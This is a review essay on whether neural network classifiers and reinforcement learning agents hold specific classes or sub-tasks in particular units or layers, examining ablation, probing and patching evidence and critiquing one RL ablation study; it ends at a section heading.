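# Evidence that image classifiers hold specific classes in particular units or layers

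## What it means for a class to be held in one part of a network

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes, such as "teapot" or "ski resort". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from examples. Several studies report that what a network learns about a class is held in particular parts of it rather than spread evenly throughout. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "held in" means, because researchers have used the idea in at least four senses, which can give opposite answers for the same network.

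A classifier learns from images that people have labeled with the correct class. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers mostly match the labels. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained networks on two collections common in this literature: ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 object classes, and Places, with 1.6 million in 365 scene classes. Researchers then test the network on images outside the training set. Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly, and class accuracy is that share for images of one class.

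In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 9 as its classes. An image passes through three convolutional layers, then two fully connected layers, then an output layer. A layer is one stage of the network, whose units all take their input from earlier stages. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a filter, a small window of weights (here five positions by five) that slides across its input and measures how well the pattern at each position matches its weights. The grid of results is the filter's feature map, and the filter and its whole map count together as one unit. Each convolutional layer in this network had 64 units. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a single neuron, which multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the results and adds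 a constant, the bias. Each fully connected layer had 512 neurons. The output layer has ten neurons, one per digit, and each produces a class score. The network's answer is the digit with the highest score, and it was right for 99.0% of the test images.

The output layer of a digit classifier has one neuron for each digit by design, so localization there is trivial. Localization is more interesting in the hidden layers, where nobody assigns units to classes.

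In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) switched off parts of a network that had learned to swing up and balance a pole, and concluded that its layers held different parts of the task. They called this consistent with earlier findings on "localized representations of specific classes" in image classifiers, and cited three studies.

### Four meanings of "localized"

The simplest meaning is that a unit responds more strongly to the class than to any other. For example, researchers show the network many images, record the unit's activity, and find that it is highest for teapots. The size of this difference is called class selectivity.

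A class can also be held in a layer in the sense that it can be decoded from the layer's activity. To test this, researchers freeze the network, record the activity of the whole layer, and train a separate simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the class from the recording. The probe is usually linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums of the activities. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the layer, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

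The remaining two meanings, necessity and sufficiency, are tested by ablation, which means switching off chosen units or layers in a trained network and measuring what changes. Zhou and colleagues ablated a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero, so that it contributed nothing for any image. A set of units is necessary for a class if ablating the set destroys recognition of the class. It is sufficient if recognition survives when the rest of the layer is ablated.

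Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran both tests on a network with 13 convolutional layers and 365 scene classes. They measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, on a balanced task where guessing scores 50%. The intact network scored 81.4%. It scored 53.5% when they removed the 20 most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, and 77.7% when they kept only those 20 in that layer. The 20 units therefore came close to being necessary and sufficient for recognizing ski resorts.

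Different tests of whether a unit holds a class can disagree. Suppose a hidden layer contains two units that both become active for zebras, and the next layer raises the zebra score if either one is active. Each unit responds to zebras, would let a probe pick them out, and is sufficient to raise the score. Neither is necessary, because if one is removed, the other still raises the score. This redundancy, in which several places hold the same information, is the main reason why a strong response is poor evidence of necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), compare the arrangement to an OR gate. They also describe components of language models that become active only when others fail, and that in one measurement compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation can understate what a component normally does.

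The results of tests for whether a unit holds a class depend on how the network is connected. If the next layer detects zebras only when a stripe unit and a horse-shape unit are active together, both units are necessary but neither is sufficient. If a unit responds to zebras but its outgoing weights are all zero, a probe will detect zebras from its activation, but ablating the unit will not change the network's output. A probe can also detect zebras when no single unit responds strongly to them, by combining the weak responses of a hundred units.

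One odd case is a unit that has the same activity for every image and only adds a constant to the zebra score. It is not selective, and its activity gives a probe no information. Yet without it the zebra score may always fall below the horse score, which would make the unit necessary. If it is the only unit kept in its layer, the network may label every image "zebra" and so classify every zebra correctly without recognizing any of them. A test of sufficiency therefore has to count false alarms as well. The balanced task of Bau and colleagues does so, since a network that always answers "ski resort" scores 50% on it.

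Trained networks show some of these gaps too. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, with the counts from one to ten as its classes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and carries a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch through all its layers, along with one extra token from which it takes its answer. To find out which tokens the network used, they copied a token's activity from a run on one image into a run on an image with a different count and checked whether the answer changed, a technique known as activation patching. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but patching a single shape's token could change the answer from one to two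 or from two to one. The late-layer result is firmer, because a low probe score may only mean that the probe is too simple for what the layer contains.

In more ordinary classifiers, the units that respond most strongly to a class are not necessarily the ones the network most needs to recognize it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, studied ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They compared each unit's activity with its attribution, an estimate of how much the unit contributed to the score of the winning class. The two can differ even in sign, because a very active unit may push the score down. For each class, they selected units by one measure or the other and ablated them. Fewer units had to be removed to eliminate recognition of a class when they were selected by attribution.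 For "black widow", removing 2% of the units greatly reduced accuracy on the spiders and left accuracy on other classes largely unchanged. They also ran the keep-only test and report networks that could classify only the chosen class. However, they scored that test with a ratio of class accuracies, which cannot by itself rule out that a network gives the same answer to nearly every image.

"Sufficient" has a second meaning in this literature, which is easily confused with the keep-only sense. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) calls face-selective units sufficient because driving them artificially pushes the model towards perceiving a face, whatever the input image. Activation patching shows sufficiency in this same sense: activity at some location can produce the answer. Other locations may be able to produce it equally well,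 as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that when several redundant parts each carry enough to flip the output alone, patching in any one of them flips it, but ablating any one may not.

### The class accuracy drop

Of the four meanings, necessity is the easiest to compare across a whole network, because one number measures it at every location. That number is the class accuracy drop:

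D(location, class) = class accuracy of the intact network − class accuracy after ablating the location

The location can be a unit, a set of units or a layer. D is measured in percentage points and is negative if the network does better on the class with the location removed. The overall accuracy drop is calculated the same way over all test images. Zhou and colleagues note that when every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops, so it can hide a large drop in one class. In a network with 365 classes, reducing accuracy on one class to zero lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points.

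The largest D in a table can occur without localization. A layer may matter more for every class, perhaps because everything downstream depends on it, or because the experimenter removed a larger share of it. A class may also be fragile, losing accuracy wherever the damage falls. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, make the same objection about language models, where a component can be critical for one task only because it is critical for all of them. When they used whole attention heads and processing blocks as the components, they found that these were necessary for most of the tasks but specific to hardly any. For each task, they compared the damage from ablating the components selected for it with the damage from ablating those selected for other tasks. The difference was 0.7 points under one selection method and 5.4 under another.

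What has to go, then, is the average effect of the layer and the average effect of the class. Localization is whatever remains in D after that:

remainder = D − (average for the layer) − (average for the class) + (overall average)

Adding back the overall average corrects for subtracting it twice, since each of the other two averages includes it. Statisticians call the remainder an interaction. The network, its three classes and the numbers in the following table are invented.

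**Invented example 1: drops in class accuracy, in points, with no localization**

| Ablated layer | Bicycle | Mushroom | Teapot | Layer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Layer 2 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 20 |
| Layer 3 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| Class average | 14 | 20 | 26 | 20 |

None of the classes is localized in one layer. Teapots lose 36 points without layer 3, the largest loss in the table, and a bar chart would make that layer look specific to teapots. But every class loses 20 points more without layer 3 than without layer 1, and teapots lose 12 points more than bicycles whichever layer is removed. Subtracting the layer 3 average and the teapot average from 36 and adding back the overall average leaves 36 − 30 − 26 + 20 = 0, and the remainder is also zero in the other eight cells.

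**Invented example 2: the same averages, with localization (remainder in brackets)**

| Ablated layer | Bicycle | Mushroom | Teapot | Layer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 12 (+8) | 6 (−4) | 12 (−4) | 10 |
| Layer 2 | 10 (−4) | 22 (+2) | 28 (+2) | 20 |
| Layer 3 | 20 (−4) | 32 (+2) | 38 (+2) | 30 |
| Class average | 14 | 20 | 26 | 20 |

The averages are all unchanged, but bicycles in layer 1 now stand out. They lose a modest 12 points without that layer, three times the 4 points expected from the averages, though they still lose more without layer 3. Teapots also lose 12 points without layer 1, but they are a fragile class, and their expected loss is 16. The table therefore supports only the relative claim that bicycles depend on layer 1 more than the averages for that layer and class would suggest. It does not show that layer 1 contains most of the network's information about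 bicycles.

With only two locations and two classes, the calculation reduces to a difference of differences. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) used this form for a network of two modules that had to identify two digits. For each module, they subtracted the strength of its link to one digit from that of its link to the other, then halved the gap between the two modules' differences. This value is twice the size of the remainder in each cell. They measured the links by probing, by ablation and by correlating activity, and all three methods gave similar trends, so the different senses of "localized" sometimes agree, at least in a toy network.

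A nonzero remainder can be misleading, because the subtraction assumes that fragility adds a fixed number of points in every layer, when it might multiply the loss instead. If one class loses 5, 10 and 15 points across three layers and another loses twice as much in each, the second class is only more fragile, yet its remainder in the last layer is 2.5 points. A crossing is better evidence. In the second table, bicycles lose more than mushrooms without layer 1 but less without layer 2, and a uniform difference in fragility can't produce that reversal, whether it adds or multiplies. Neuropsychologists look for a similar pattern, called double dissociation, in patients with brain injuries.

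The remainder can also reflect chance. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the remainder in this kind of model as a mixture of interaction and random error, and a single measurement per cell cannot separate them. Meyes and colleagues ablated a random half of a layer's units 100 times in their digit network and averaged the results, which evens out chance differences in which units are removed but not in which images are in the test set. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so one image accounts for two percentage points of class accuracy, and a remainder of 8 points, like the one for bicycles, would amount to four images.

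## The reinforcement learning study that relied on these findings

*How Do You Act?* is about networks that control movement rather than label images. Meyes and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually adjusts itself to collect more reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, and its return is the total reward collected.

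The study used three standard simulated tasks. In cart-pole swing-up, a pole hangs from a cart on a rail, and the agent has to move the cart to swing the pole up and then keep it upright. Pendulum swing-up has the same goal, but the pendulum hangs from a fixed pivot instead of a cart. In cart-pole balance, the pole starts upright and the agent only has to keep it from falling.

The training method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains an actor network, which turns the current state of the environment into an action, alongside a critic network, which estimates how much reward the action will bring. The researchers made all the ablations in the actor, the agent's policy network, which has two fully connected hidden layers, with 400 units in layer 1 and 300 in layer 2. After 800,000 time steps of training per task, the intact agents reached returns of 886.4 on cart-pole swing-up,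 −275.87 on pendulum swing-up and 1,000 on cart-pole balance. To compare the tasks, the researchers rescaled the returns so that the intact agent scored 1 and the lowest return was 0.

To ablate a unit, they held its output at zero for a whole episode. They always ablated a window of neighboring units in one layer, covering between 5% and 90% of it, and moved the window along the layer ten units at a time. A 30% window in layer 1, for example, covers 120 units and has 29 positions. The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so each window is an arbitrary sample of the layer. Large windows overlap heavily, though. A 90% window in layer 1 has only five positions, which all remove the same 320 units in the middle, so the results for the largest windows are nearly repeats of a single ablation.

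### Results by layer and task

On average, the return fell as the windows grew, at a rate that depended on the layer and the task. For both swing-up agents, it fell slowly and steadily as more of layer 1 was removed. Removing a 30% window lowered their returns at most positions, had no effect at some, and raised them at a few. The balancing agent's return generally did not fall until more than 50% of layer 1 was gone.

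In layer 2, by contrast, even small ablations caused a sudden, large drop in performance on both cart-pole tasks. When 30% of the layer was ablated, all but two of the window positions seriously damaged performance. The pendulum agent's performance fell very little with up to a third of layer 2 missing, and some ablations improved its return.

**How the three agents responded to ablation**

| Task | Needs a swing-up | Has a cart | Units removed from layer 1 | Units removed from layer 2 |
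|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Yes | Yes | Steady decline | Sudden drop |
| Pendulum swing-up | Yes | No | Steady decline | Little loss up to 33% |
| Cart-pole balance | No | Yes | Little loss up to 50% | Sudden drop |

The inference is based on the last two columns. Damage to layer 1 hurts the two tasks that need a swing-up but not the third, so layer 1 holds the swing-up. Damage to layer 2 hurts the two tasks with a cart but not the third, so layer 2 holds control of the cart. Meyes and colleagues concluded that a network represents linked objectives, such as swinging up a pole and controlling a cart, in different places.

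They then called their observations "consistent with previously reported findings" on localized classes in image classifiers. They cited a 2016 study by Veit, Wilber and Belongie that removed layers from residual networks, a 2018 article by Olah and colleagues on tracing class scores back to units, and a 2019 paper by Rafegas and colleagues on indexing the selectivity of neurons. They did not say which result from each work they meant.

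Meyes had also led two ablation studies of image classifiers in 2019, but the paper cites those for a different point, that some ablations do no harm and others improve performance. It attributes the harmless ones to spare capacity or redundancy. For the helpful ones, it suggests that some units play competing roles, so removing the units on one side improves the agent's performance.

### Problems with the inference

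The pendulum agent is vulnerable to damage in layer 1 and robust to it in layer 2, while the balancing agent shows the opposite pattern. Balancing is therefore not simply an easier task that an agent can perform despite any damage.

But each row of the table is a different network. The three agents learned separately, so layer 1 of the balancing agent shares no units with layer 1 of the pendulum agent, and the same layer need not have the same function in both. Only the cart-pole swing-up agent has to both swing up a pole and control a cart, and damage to either layer impaired its performance. With one agent per task, the crossing might also reflect chance differences between the three training runs. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) describes a better-controlled design, for a robot that learned several behaviors in turn. The design compares interventions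 of the same size on two parts of a network, in pairs of runs with the same random seed and training history, so the runs in a pair differ mainly in which part the experimenters disturbed.

The tasks also differ in ways other than the swing-up and the cart. Both cart tasks come from OpenAI's Roboschool environments, and the pendulum task comes from OpenAI Gym. The pendulum task also has a different reward scale, as its negative return shows. Anything else the two cart tasks share would fit the layer 2 results as well as "control of the cart" does.

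Task difficulty could still explain part of the pattern, especially why the balancing agent can do without half of layer 1. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) estimates how many adjustable numbers a network needs to learn a task. It trains the network within a random subspace of its parameters and increases the number of dimensions until performance is satisfactory. On an inverted pendulum task, four dimensions were enough for a network with 562 parameters to get a perfect score. Making a simulated humanoid walk took 700 dimensions, and playing the video game Pong took 6,000.

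Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by pruning. They trained an agent, deleted the 20% of its weights with the smallest magnitude, reset the rest to their starting values, and repeated the cycle many times. On the Cart-Pole balancing task, this removed the inputs for the cart's position and velocity. Agents that received only the pole's angle and angular velocity still learned the task. Early layers also lost more of their weights than later ones, although the amount depended on the weights' initial size. A layer of 400 units that needs to pass on two numbers has far more units than it needs, so its robustness is not evidence that it would otherwise be used to swing the pole up.

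Layer 2 may be fragile because it feeds the action directly. Two of the three researchers had earlier studied a robot that guides a metal loop along a wire. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) divided the second-to-last layer of the robot's actor network into ten groups of units and ablated one group at a time. Each ablation shifted the robot's action in one direction, whatever image the network received. If ablating layer 2 has the same effect in the control tasks, it gives the agent a constant push to one side. This could easily topple a pole on a cart or drive the cart to the end of its rail, while a pendulum on a fixed pivot might tolerate it. Layer 2 would then look specific to carts even if it held no information about them. Measuring how the action changes after each ablation would test this conjecture.

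The analogy with image classes is also flawed, because researchers can measure a class accuracy drop for every class in a classifier, but the actor has no separate output for swinging up or for controlling the cart. It produces one action at each time step. Swinging up and balancing are successive phases of an episode, and controlling the cart is part of both. The return sums the rewards from the whole episode, so a low return can mean that the pole never went up or that it went up and fell.

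Meyes and colleagues did look at the phases separately in a few cases, and the results count against their inference. They recorded a layer's activity at each time step of cart-pole swing-up and plotted the recordings in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that places similar patterns of activity close together. In the intact agent, the activity followed one path during the swing-up, jumped to another as the agent steadied the pole, and then alternated between two paths during balancing. They also showed two damaged agents whose returns were about half the normal level. Both swung the pole up and held it briefly. The agent with damage in layer 1 then dropped the pole and tried again. With damage in layer 2, the pole fell and spun at high speed until the end of the episode.

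Both damaged agents could swing the pole up but failed to balance it. If layer 1 held the swing-up behavior, damage there should have kept the pole from rising. Two examples can't establish whether it did, but scoring swing-up and balancing separately for every window would test this directly, using only one agent.

The evidence for localization is stronger within layer 1 than between the layers. In the cart-pole swing-up agent, removing units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made the agent fail, while removing most other windows of 20 units left its return close to normal. Some small groups of units therefore matter much more than others, though the return does not measure what those units do. Individual units in the intact agent were only weakly correlated with its actions, so the researchers suggested that units contribute as members of larger groups.

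The researchers had studied "a single agent solving three distinct control tasks", so they called the universality of their results "strongly limited" and said the implications for other networks and tasks were unclear. They planned to repeat the study on more of both.

### Other tests in reinforcement learning agents

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained one network to control a simulated rat in four tasks, including jumping over gaps and touching a ball twice with a precise delay. The network has a core layer, which combines vision with the sense of body position, followed by one or more policy layers, which produce the movements. During the ball task, the researchers held selected units at their average activity. Doing this to 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump that the rat used to reach the ball. When they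 did it to core units, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed its target.

This is closer to what *How Do You Act?* claimed, since different layers of one network contribute different things to the same behavior. However, the division is partly built in, because the core learned only from the critic's training signal and the policy layers only from the actor's. The silencing experiments also covered only two trained networks. The split is between choosing where to go and carrying out the movement, rather than one layer per sub-task, and the policy layers reused similar activity across tasks.

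*Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling* (2017) also found that tasks shared many neurons. In one agent trained on several games, a large fraction of the neurons fired for many of them. The paper counts a neuron as firing for a game if it is active in at least 1% of the time steps. This measures only activity, and with such a low threshold, a neuron could count as shared even if it mattered for only one game.

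Lillian and colleagues trained their wire-following robot's network from scratch five times and grouped the 50 resulting ablations by their effect on the robot's actions. Three of the six clusters contained ablations from all five networks and three from four of them, and the researchers concluded that each network had regions with similar functions. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because chance would produce nearly as much. If each network's ten ablations fell at random into six equally likely clusters, a cluster would contain ablations from about 4.2 of the five networks on average, compared with the observed 4.5. No single ablation completely destroyed a network's ability to perform an action.

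Later studies have mostly looked for sub-tasks in particular units. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's three recurrent layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel is a unit with a map of the board. The researchers inspected the channels and classified 59 as path channels, some of which represent where boxes will move and others where the agent will move.

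They then erased what chosen channels carried over from one time step to the next. Erasing this from the 59 path channels reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which still reduced the rate by 41.3%. The agent's plan therefore depends much more on some units than on others. But the path channels are spread over all three layers, and this ablation compared planning with everything else, not one sub-task with another. The closest they came to comparing sub-tasks was editing the channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels. The researchers attribute the difference to the agent channels mattering only when the agent is not pushing a box.

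In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found a more distributed representation in a maze-solving agent. The agent sometimes heads for a piece of cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner, where the cheese had been during training. About halfway through its network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity of these channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Changing just one of the 32,768 activity values at that stage could draw the agent towards a chosen spot. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it. The researchers describe the representation of the goal as redundant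 and distributed.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the importance of units by protecting them instead of removing them. They scored each neuron by how reliably activity above or below its own average predicted success at a task. While a simulated robot arm learned a second task, they limited how much the highest-scoring neurons could change. Across three pairs of tasks, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.41 to 0.70 when they protected randomly chosen neurons. The choice of neurons mattered, but the experiment does not establish that the network needs those neurons for one task only.

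The clearest separation of sub-tasks comes from agents whose training encouraged it. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small policy networks to move through grids, with a penalty on connections between distant neurons. Like the actor in *How Do You Act?*, these networks had two hidden layers. They developed modules that each handled movement along one axis. The modules ran side by side through both hidden layers, so each layer was divided between them. Disabling one module in a three-dimensional task reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and disabling one in another task reduced up and down moves by 95%. The separation was less complete in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%. By the time modules appeared,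 the penalty had also lowered returns by about 11% to 13% in two of the three environments and by 0.8% in the third.

A visible module may also contribute less than its place in the network suggests. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small cart-pole network whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. It has a controller, two intermediate modules and two action modules. Cutting the direct connections from the controller to the action modules left only the route through the intermediate modules, and returns fell to between 10 and 32, compared with 22.8 for a random policy. The intermediate modules could not run the policy by themselves. They absorbed some of the controller's output and so regulated how much of it reached the action modules.

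## Removing whole layers from residual networks

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) is the earliest of the three studies that Meyes and colleagues cited for localized classes. Veit and colleagues deleted and shuffled parts of residual networks, a design that had recently made it possible to train classifiers with over a thousand layers. They reported every result as an error over all test images and none for a single class, so the paper cannot directly support the claim that classes are localized, but it does limit what that claim could mean.

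### Paths through a residual network

In an ordinary network, each layer replaces the output of the layer before it. A residual network consists of blocks that add to their input instead:

y = x + f(x)

Here x is the block's input and f is a short series of operations, in this study two convolutions, each preceded by a normalization and a step that sets negative values to zero. The x on its own is the skip connection, which carries the input past f unchanged. A few downsampling blocks also shrink the feature maps, dividing the network into groups of blocks. Within each group, the feature maps are the same size.

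With three blocks and an input y₀, substituting each block's output into the next gives:

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The input y₀ appears eight times in the last line, once for each path from input to output.

**The eight paths through three residual blocks**

| Blocks on the path | Which blocks | Number of paths |
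|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (skip connections only) | 1 |
| 1 | f₁; f₂; f₃ | 3 |
| 2 | f₁ and f₂; f₁ and f₃; f₂ and f₃ | 3 |
| 3 | f₁, f₂ and f₃ | 1 |

A path goes either through f or around it at each block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. The number of paths through exactly k blocks is the number of ways to choose k blocks from n, or n!/(k!(n − k)!). Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. In a network with 54 blocks, the average path goes through 27 of them, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

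These eight routes through the network are not separate terms that add up to the output. Because f₃ is nonlinear, applying it to a sum of inputs is not the same as applying it to each input and adding the results, so each path's contribution depends on the others.

Deleting a block means replacing y = x + f(x) with y = x. This removes the half of the network's paths that go through f. An ordinary network has only one path from layer to layer, so deleting any layer breaks it.

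### Deleting and reordering blocks

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images in ten classes. Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer version of VGG, an ordinary convolutional design, and gave every layer 128 channels so that they could remove any single layer. They did not retrain either network after removing parts of it.

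Deleting any single layer from VGG raised its error to 90%, which is chance level with ten classes. Deleting a single block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except that deleting a downsampling block had a modest effect. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly, though its downsampling blocks mattered more.

When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly. With ten of the 54 blocks gone, it was around 20%, more than triple the 6.1% error of a full network of this size, though they describe this as a slight drop in performance. With 20 blocks gone, performance fell severely. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is a slip). Shorter paths are more likely to survive. For paths through x blocks, the fraction left after d deletions is the number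 of ways to choose x blocks from the n − d that remain, divided by the number of ways to choose x from all n. After ten deletions, about 10% of the ten-block paths are left, but only 0.04% of the 27-block paths.

The researchers also swapped random pairs of blocks with matching dimensions, so that some later operations ran before earlier ones. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of disorder.

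Finally, they measured the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights. They ran images forward through the whole trained network, then sent the gradient back through f in k randomly chosen blocks and through the skip connection in all the others. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially as k grew. They multiplied its average size at each path length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. As a check, they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, so that path lengths centered on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% of a network trained with all its blocks.

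### What the deletions imply about classes

Robustness to losing any one block is evidence against one strong form of localization, in which a class depends entirely on a single block. This evidence is weaker when there are more classes. If deleting a block had destroyed recognition of one CIFAR-10 class and spared the other nine, the overall error would have risen by about nine points, which would have been obvious. On ImageNet, the same loss would have added at most 0.1 points. Partial effects could have gone unnoticed on either dataset.

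Deleting one block at a time does not rule out weaker forms of localization, because with redundancy a class may depend on a particular set of blocks without needing any one of them. Deleting several blocks at random could have revealed such sets, but only if the results had been broken down by class.

VGG's fragility is not evidence for localization either, because a layer whose loss reduces the whole network to guessing matters to every class. If the damaged network gave the same answer to every image, it would score 100% on one class and zero on the other nine. A table of class accuracy drops would then show a huge difference between classes that had nothing to do with where the network holds them. Removing only part of a layer is more informative. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes et al., 2019) did this to each layer of VGG-19 and found some layers much more important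 for certain classes than for others.

Veit and colleagues attributed the robustness of residual networks to their many paths, which they compared to an ensemble of separate networks whose answers are averaged. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed instead that all the blocks in a group estimate the same features, the first one roughly and the later ones more precisely. Their explanation has clearer implications for where features are held. To test it, they ran 5,000 ImageNet images through a 50-layer residual network and compared each block's output with the final output of its group. The difference averaged close to zero in the first three of the four groups, and its spread shrank from block to block in all four. They also reproduced an example of one filter at three successive blocks. The nine image patches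 that activated it most in the first block showed three light sources and six shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections.

If this is right, the blocks in a group share whatever information they hold about a class, and removing one block only reduces precision somewhat. Consistent with this, *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) found that in a trained 110-layer network, the term f(x) that a block adds to its input x was tiny compared with x in every block except the first of each group.

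Some residual networks are less robust. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) dropped single blocks from four designs trained on CIFAR-10. The two designs with extra convolutions between their groups of blocks held up well. In the other two, only the first convolution lay outside the blocks, and dropping the first block was catastrophic, though dropping most later blocks had little effect. The researchers also found that the last few blocks of a 110-layer network corrected many borderline images, whose label flips if a probability changes by less than 10%. A class with many borderline images would probably lose more accuracy than others whichever late block was missing, which would make the class fragile but would not show that a particular block holds it.

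### Gates that depend on the image

Highway networks, which slightly predate residual networks, provide evidence that is closer to the claim about classes. In *Training Very Deep Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) gave every unit a gate T, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the layer's input:

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

H is the layer's usual operation. The unit copies its input when T is near 0 and replaces it with the output of H when T is near 1. The gate T varies with the image, so recording it shows which units change their input for which images.

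The researchers examined two networks with 50 fully connected hidden layers, 49 of them gated, with 50 units in each. One had learned MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the other CIFAR-100, a collection of color images in 100 classes. They compared each gate's average activity over all training images with its average over the images of one class. For the digits 0 and 7, the differences were substantial and lay within the first 15 layers. For two CIFAR-100 classes, they were sparser and spread over all the layers. Veit and colleagues instead cite an earlier, shorter report by the same researchers, *Highway Networks* (2015), which shows gate activity for single images but does not compare classes.

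This result ties differences between classes to a location in the network, but it is weak evidence. It covers four classes, shown as color maps, with no measure of how large the differences are and no comparison with random groups of images. It also shows activity without testing whether that activity is necessary for recognizing the class. Zeros and sevens have ink in different places, which alone could make the early gates differ in a network that takes in raw pixels.

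Srivastava and colleagues tested whether each layer was necessary by closing all its gates, so that it only copied its input. On MNIST, closing any of the early layers raised the error significantly, but closing any of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. On CIFAR-100, closing any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably reduced performance. The layers whose gates distinguished 0 from 7 were therefore among the necessary ones. But the experiment measured only total performance on the training images, so those layers may have been equally necessary for all ten digits.

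*Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs* (Veit and Belongie, 2017) places a small gate before each residual block that determines whether an image goes through the block or skips it. Training penalized the squared difference between the share of images for which a block ran and a target share. With a target of 40%, the average ImageNet image used 10.8 of the 16 blocks in a 50-layer network.

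Veit and Belongie then plotted how often each block ran for each of the 1,000 classes. The blocks that ran differed clearly between animals and man-made objects, and also differed among birds, mammals and reptiles. Nearly all of this variation came after the second downsampling block, though the downsampling blocks and the last blocks ran for every image.

This paper would have been a better citation for Meyes and colleagues than the one from 2016, but it does not fully support their claim, because the specialization is by broad category and the training encouraged it. Veit and Belongie write that nothing in the training objective rewards class-specific layers, but also that the penalty guides the network towards putting what only related categories need into separate layers. An ordinary residual network has no such penalty. How often a block runs for birds also does not measure how much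 accuracy on birds would fall without it.

A block in an ordinary residual network might still matter more for some images than for others. Errors accumulated when Veit and colleagues deleted blocks in 2016. *BlockDrop* (2017) suggests this happened because they removed the same blocks for every image, when the best blocks to drop depend on the image.

### Resetting layers instead of deleting them

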